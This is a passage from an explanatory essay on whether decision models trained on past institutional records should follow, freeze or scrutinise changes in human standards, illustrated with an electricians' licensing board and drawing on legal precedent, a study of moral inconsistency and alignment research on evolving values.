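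Re-marking old scripts can also help explain why a model and human markers have started to disagree. Suppose a model trained on the 2024 marks gives this year's essays an average of 14.3, while human markers give them 13.7. The markers may have become stricter, or pupils may have learned to write long, formulaic essays that the model overrates. If the markers now also give the 2024 essays 0.6 marks less on average than those essays originally received, they have probably become stricter. If the 2024 essays get the same marks as before, the disagreement is more likely due to a change in the essays.

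Each new version of the model needs the same check, since it may mark differently from the one it replaces. Developers should compare the two versions' average marks for different kinds of essay as well as overall. A new version could give long essays one mark more and short essays one mark less, yet leave the overall average unchanged.

### Preserving a standard in a learned system

Suppose the electricians' board wants its model to keep applying the 2024 standard. Naming the year matters because small errors accumulate if the board compares each year only with the one before. If each comparison has a random error of about one percentage point, ten in a row have a combined error of about three points (one point times the square root of ten). Comparing directly with 2024 keeps the error at about one point, as long as the board still has suitable files from that year.

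The board also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. If it adjusts the model each year until the approval rate matches a prediction, the match can't show that the standard has stayed the same. Instead, its members could re-decide anchor cases from 2024 under the 2024 criteria. To find out whether electricians themselves have improved, the board could give the same practical test each year, as NFER does with its questions.

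Finally, the board should decide in advance what would make it revise the model. Ofqual's principles commit it to being cautious, treating rises and falls consistently, and publishing its reasons. But its 2026 statement doesn't define how large a change must be, or how many years it must last, to count as "clear and sustained", so it is hard to check whether Ofqual treated English and maths alike. The board could set a more precise rule, such as reviewing the model whenever the annual practical test result differs from the 2024 result by more than 3 points in the same direction for two years running.

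## Which changes a system should follow

Ofqual has chosen to keep its standard constant, and it publishes its reasons for any adjustment. Most institutions haven't made that choice, so when their decisions shift, the people who run a model trained on their records have to decide whether the model should shift too. Some apparent shifts are only inconsistency, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

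### How often people contradict themselves

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this inconsistency with a difficult moral choice. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

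On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who guessed at random would do so about 34–38% of the time, rather than 50%, because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often. Participants were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

Unstable people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues measured how consistently each participant answered repeated scenarios, and how closely simple models fitted to that participant's separate sessions agreed with one another. They compared the 153 people who were in the less stable half on both measures with the 147 who were in the more stable half on both. When they trained a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When they trained GPT-2, an early language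 model, on everyone's answers together, it was 5 points higher. No model could close all of this gap. If a person departs unpredictably from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer is wrong 20% of the time.

A changed answer can also mean that someone has reconsidered. The participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. Suppose one of them, Dana, weighs children, waiting time and years of life gained in the first session, but only years of life gained in the fifth. Dana may be tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have concluded after 240 choices that parents should not get priority over people without children. Both explanations fit the same choices, so a model fitted to those choices can show that children stopped mattering to Dana but not why. Keswani and colleagues think a system should ignore the effects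 of tiredness and follow a considered change of view. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

Repeating a scenario within a session helps a little to distinguish change over time from momentary inconsistency. If answers given minutes apart disagree as often as answers given a week apart, momentary inconsistency is enough to explain both. In the study, models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the correlation between time apart and agreement was −0.12). A model fitted to only 60 choices is imprecise, but that imprecision should not grow with the time between sessions, so some participants probably did change how they decided. Boredom with the survey could still explain the change.

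The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over a few days. Officials who apply written rules may be steadier, but may also change more over several years.

Random inconsistency matters less for an institution's overall approval rate, because the errors mostly cancel out. A board that would approve half its applicants still approves about half if its members reverse one decision in ten at random. A lasting fall in approvals therefore needs another explanation.

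### A fall in approvals without a new rule

Suppose the electricians' board receives 200 applications a year from people with enough experience, a good exam mark and one complaint against them. Last year it approved 120, or 60%. This year it approved 80, or 40%. The board has the same seven members and has announced no new rule. It also re-decided a set of old files and refused more of them than before, so a change in the applicants doesn't explain the drop. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times.

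Nobody has asked the members why, and the decision records fit two explanations. The members may have concluded that they had been too lenient, because a house burned down in March after faulty work by an electrician whom the board had licensed despite a complaint. Or they may be trying to save time, because the board's backlog doubled this year and refusing someone with a complaint is faster than finding out whether the complaint was justified.

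The clerk's model, trained on last year's decisions, still gives these applicants a 60% chance. The clerk could defend at least four policies:

| Policy | Chance of approval in the model | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current practice | 40% | New decisions |
| Keep last year's standard | 60% | Choosing a different reference year |
| Follow changes made with authority and reasons | 60% | A new rule that the board adopts and explains |
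| Follow changes the members endorse on reflection | Unknown until they review the refusals | The result of the review |

Either mistake would affect about 40 people a year. If the fire gave the members a good reason to be stricter, a model that stays at 60% favours electricians whom the board now considers unsafe. If the members were rushing because of the backlog, a model that moves to 40% disadvantages people for a reason unrelated to their work.

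### Following current practice

The members hold the licensing power now, and they may know things that nobody has written down. For example, inspectors may have told them that electricians with a complaint against them often fail later inspections. A model that follows the members' decisions can use this knowledge before anyone writes it down. It also gives an applicant the same chance of a license this week as the members would.

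How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A lawyer who wants to know a client's chances needs the 40% figure, whether or not the board had good reasons. It becomes a problem when the model recommends or decides, because it then helps create the practice it follows. ICE's detention tool is an example of this danger. Officials revised it to match officers' decisions without checking whether those decisions were justified.

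A model can also exaggerate a change. Suppose it approves everyone whose estimated chance of approval is above 50%. It would approve all 200 applicants with one complaint under last year's standard and refuse all 200 under this year's, although the board's approvals fell only from 120 to 80. A clerk who wants the model to follow the board therefore has to check its decisions as well as its probabilities, and should probably send these borderline cases to the board members.

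Frequent updates can also cause what Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) call "update opacity", where users may not understand why the same input now gives a different output. An electrician who was refused a licence in June, when a colleague with the same record got one in May, would want an explanation. The electrician could truthfully be told that "the model was retrained on recent decisions", but still wouldn't know what had been wrong with the application.

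### Keeping the standard of a chosen period

A fixed standard treats the May and June applicants alike. It also protects people who planned around the old standard, such as an electrician who didn't contest an unfair complaint because one complaint had rarely mattered. Unlike the participants in the kidney study, a fixed model gives the same answer when given the same facts.

In *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt connects this to legal certainty, people's ability to foresee the legal consequences of what they do. If the board's standard can change without notice, applicants cannot prepare for it.

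But keeping a model at an old standard can mean treating current applicants unequally. If the model handles half of the applications by last year's standard and the members handle the other half by this year's, one person can have a 60% chance of success while another with an identical record has a 40% chance in the same week. Keeping the old standard gives equal treatment only if the members also keep it or no longer decide such cases.

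Someone also has to choose which period to use as the standard. If the board approved 42% of these applicants two years ago, 60% last year and 40% this year, last year looks like the exception. The clerk would need a reason to treat it as the standard other than that the model was trained on that year's decisions.

### Lock-in

Several legal scholars worry that institutions will keep an old standard without choosing to. Crootof (2019) argues in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that turning rules and procedures into algorithms makes them more permanent. Courts that follow precedent already change slowly, so combining judges with AI systems could slow legal change further and reduce the courts' legitimacy.

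The electricians' board could reach this point through ordinary record-keeping. Suppose the model decides 95% of applications with one complaint and approves 60% of those, while the members decide the other 5% and approve 40% of theirs. The combined approval rate is 59%. A clerk who looked at the whole file would hardly notice that the members had become stricter, and a model retrained on it would learn almost exactly the old standard. To avoid this, the clerk should mark which decisions came from the model and leave them out of the training data.

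Court rulings are also a problem for a model that learns whatever pattern best fits past cases, because a judge who decides a hard case often intends the ruling to govern later ones. If an appeals court holds that the board must ignore complaints from an applicant's business rivals, every later case of that kind should come out differently. But in a file of 1,000 cases, that ruling is a single record, and ordinary training gives it no more weight than any other.

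Hildebrandt goes further and argues that some difference between the training data and later cases is desirable in a constitutional democracy, because it shows that the law is developing. Very accurate predictions could therefore be a bad sign if courts had started to follow them. She also thinks the law should develop through interpretation, argument and deliberate decisions, not through faulty statistical inferences. That view would count against following the board's 40% until somebody had defended it.

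A related concern applies to rules that programmers write into software. In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), Hildebrandt points out that people can interpret a written law in different ways, so they can contest an official's reading, and a court has to give reasons for choosing one. A programmer who writes "refuse if complaints > 0" has already decided what counts as a complaint, perhaps without noticing that anyone could disagree.

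Data-driven legal tools can influence the law even when a judge makes every final decision. According to McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, they affect which precedents a lawyer finds, which cases a court treats as important and what a first draft contains. If a search tool ranks older approaches highest, lawyers may argue for newer ones less often, giving judges fewer chances to adopt them.

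Delacroix (2022), in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, argues that users need to be able to understand and contest a system five years from now as well as when it is new, because ethical and legal practices depend on people continually reworking conflicting values. *Keep the change*, from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, reports Delacroix's related warning that people may lose the habit of questioning norms if automated systems leave them no room to hesitate and interpret. After five years of approving whatever the model recommends, for example, the board's members might have no view of their own about complaints.

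These are arguments about what could happen, and the evidence from real institutions is mixed. ICE revised its detention tool repeatedly, so putting a standard into software did not make the standard hard to change. Patent examiners hardly changed their decisions after the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling in *Mayo*, even though no model was involved. Engineers can retrain a model in days, while replacing a court's judges may take years. Lock-in seems most likely where nobody has the job or the budget to update the system, and where people decide too few cases themselves to notice that their own views have changed.

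### Following changes made with authority and reasons

A clerk could avoid both automatic copying and lock-in by asking who made a change and whether they explained it. American law similarly requires federal agencies to explain changes in policy. For years, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, did not treat an isolated swear word as indecent. It changed this policy in 2004 and later ruled against Fox over two live award shows at which celebrities had sworn. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the commission had explained its change well enough.

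Under that ruling, an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, and it can't ignore a rule that is still in force. The law must permit the new policy, and the agency must give good reasons for it, but the agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

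The Court later applied this principle in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), when it refused to defer to a Labor Department rule on overtime pay at car dealerships because dealers had relied on the opposite policy for decades and the department had barely explained the change. In 2020 the Court set aside the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to people who had come to the United States as children, partly because officials had not properly considered how people had relied on it.

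In the second part of the Fox dispute, in 2012, the Court threw out the commission's findings against Fox because the broadcasts had aired before the new policy, so Fox had not had fair notice. An engineer should therefore record both when officials start to apply a new rule and which earlier conduct it covers. If the electricians' board announces in September that one type of complaint is now serious, it may still have to judge a complaint of that type from the previous year under the old policy.

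The *Fox* rule applies to federal agencies, and state law governs a state licensing board, but the clerk can borrow the principle. The board has adopted no new rule on complaints, so the model stays at 60%, and the clerk reports the gap to the members. They can adopt a stricter rule and explain it, or return to their earlier practice. Until they decide, the clerk could ask them to write one sentence explaining each refusal in this group. This would make hasty refusals less convenient and produce the evidence the kidney study lacked.

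It is not always clear whether a policy has changed. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids said that the Food and Drug Administration had changed the evidence it required. The Supreme Court mostly disagreed, finding the agency's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. A court might likewise see the fall from 60% to 40% as 200 separate judgments about individual electricians, with no change of policy to explain. Institutions can also deny that they have changed anything. The patent office's 2025 memoranda announced no new practice, yet its appeal board soon upheld far fewer eligibility rejections, so a model that waited for the office to acknowledge a change would have missed it.

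Stated reasons can also be false or poor. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived. ICE acknowledged its 2014 revision and gave a reason for it, but the reason was largely that officers would override the tool less often. A clerk who checks only that a reason exists would have to accept that revision.

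Some institutions are also entitled to change their standards without announcing a new rule. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court has allowed federal agencies to develop policy case by case. Common-law courts often change a rule through a series of rulings, with judges presenting each one as a small step from the last. Juries usually give no reasons. Jurors deciding whether a driver took reasonable care apply the expectations of their own time, so jurors today may judge phone use at the wheel more harshly than jurors did in 1995. Part of the purpose of a jury is to bring such expectations into the law, so a model of negligence cases that ignored unexplained changes would miss changes that juries are meant to make.

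### Following changes that people endorse on reflection

The clerk could also check whether the board's members endorse their own change by asking them to decide some cases again. Suppose the clerk mixes 40 of this year's refusals with 40 of last year's approvals, removes the dates and decisions, and gives the members enough time to investigate each complaint. If they now approve 30 of the 40 refused applicants, haste probably caused much of the fall in approvals. If they refuse 35 again and also reject many of last year's approvals because of dangerous wiring, they have probably reconsidered. The model would stay near 60% in the first case and move towards 40% in the second.

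This policy addresses the problem in the kidney study. Keswani and colleagues note that some training methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, while others treat inconsistent choices as noise. For the board, the first kind would move the model towards 40%, and the second might keep it closer to 60%. An engineer can choose between them only after learning why the decisions changed, and the review is a way to find out.

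At half an hour per file, seven members would spend 280 hours in total reading 80 files, and a board with a growing backlog may not have that time. The clerk could give each file to only two members, which would take 80 hours, but the result would then depend more on which members read the file.

Reflection may also fail to produce a stable answer. In the kidney study, people's answers were less stable in scenarios they found difficult, and longer thinking times were associated with slightly less stable answers. A group of 55 participants each kept a broadly similar way of deciding across sessions but still gave inconsistent answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that such people may not have settled preferences yet, or may prefer to weigh many facts afresh each time. Applicants with one complaint are difficult cases for the board, so a second careful review could contradict the first.

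The members may also defend their past decisions. Someone who refused an applicant because of the backlog can easily find a respectable reason when the clerk asks for one. Removing the old decisions from the files helps, as it did when pathologists regraded old samples, as long as the members don't recognise the applicants.

Even if all seven members agree, they have endorsed the change only as individuals. They could adopt the stricter standard as a rule at their next meeting, and then applicants would know about it. For a board with the power to make rules, reflection is most useful as preparation for an open decision. It is more useful on its own when nobody has that power, such as when a hospital trains a system on the judgments of many independent doctors.

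### Alignment research on changing values

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, face the same question on a larger scale. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists change over time as one of the field's three main challenges. It describes a model in which people's values are a hidden state that changes, and an AI system sees only indirect evidence of them, such as people's choices. The system is judged on how well it does over the whole period. The electricians' board fits this model, with its standard as the hidden state and its decisions as the evidence.

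ProgressGym, a benchmark that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to test systems on this problem. It represented the values of different periods using nine centuries of texts and 18 language models further trained on historical texts. Its tasks included keeping up with changing values, predicting how they would change next, and handling the influence that people and AI systems have on each other. The benchmark let researchers compare methods on changes that had really happened.

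Its name suggests an assumption that moral change over these centuries was mostly progress. If that is true, a system that learns to continue the trend will usually improve. An institution can't assume this. If the clerk extended the board's trend from 60% to 40%, the prediction for next year would be 20%, and acting on it would mean refusing people under a standard that nobody had applied yet. Historical texts also represent only the people who could write and whose work survived, which leaves out most of the population in the earlier centuries.

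Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used equations and simulations to study what happens when everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based on the past, and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society keep moving, and users gradually learn the new ones from experience. For a single user and a steady rate of change, the user lags behind by

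(α + λ) / (λw)

steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the paper's default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, it is 20. If the assistant updated four times as fast, the lag would be 25.

Sudden changes gave a similar result. After a large shock, simulated users with a weak pull (0.1) soon recovered, while those with a strong pull (0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the simulation lasted only 120 steps after the shock, which partly explains why these users didn't recover. With the default learning rates and no further change in society, the equations imply that the gap shrinks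 by about 63% every 46 steps with the weak pull and every 128 steps with the strong one.

In one extension, society's institutions also move towards the population's average values. This matters for the lock-in argument because people who lag behind then hold the institutions back. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants at the default settings, it changes at a third of that speed.

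These results follow from the equations and do not measure real users. The model also assumes that a best set of values exists at every moment, so catching up with it faster is an improvement by definition. The paper proposes an assistant that weakens its pull and updates faster when its user is far from the best values. To do the same, the clerk would need to know whether 40% or 60% was closer to the right standard for electricians with one complaint. If the backlog caused the fall, faster updating would only copy the mistake sooner. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary, but their measure of success cannot reward such resistance.

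They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change over time should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves together. If the clerk gave equal weight to the board's last two years, the model would predict 50%. This limits the damage if either year's standard was a mistake, but the board never applied the blended standard, and its members might have trouble explaining it to an applicant.

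In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that "human values" give an AI system a definite target. People disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change. AI systems may also cause some of that change. If the board's members see the model's 60% estimate before every decision, they may drift back towards it, and the clerk could then mistake the model's influence for evidence that the estimate had been right.

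Großmann finds it more plausible that AI should follow principles from a fair process, since people will never agree on a single set of values, but objects that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. That objection is weaker for a licensing board than for humanity as a whole, because a statute usually specifies who may change the board's rules, how they must vote and where an applicant can appeal. People can still argue that the procedure is unfair, but they don't have to invent one before the clerk can act. Großmann also accepts that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Licensing fits that description better than the work of a general-purpose assistant does.

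Negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted, and Großmann also argues that we should assess AI systems in the same way, against a target set beforehand. If the board adopts a stricter rule on complaints in September, the model's approvals from May were not errors under the standard it had at the time. The clerk should keep those approvals in the test records for the old rule and relabel them only when training a model for the new one.
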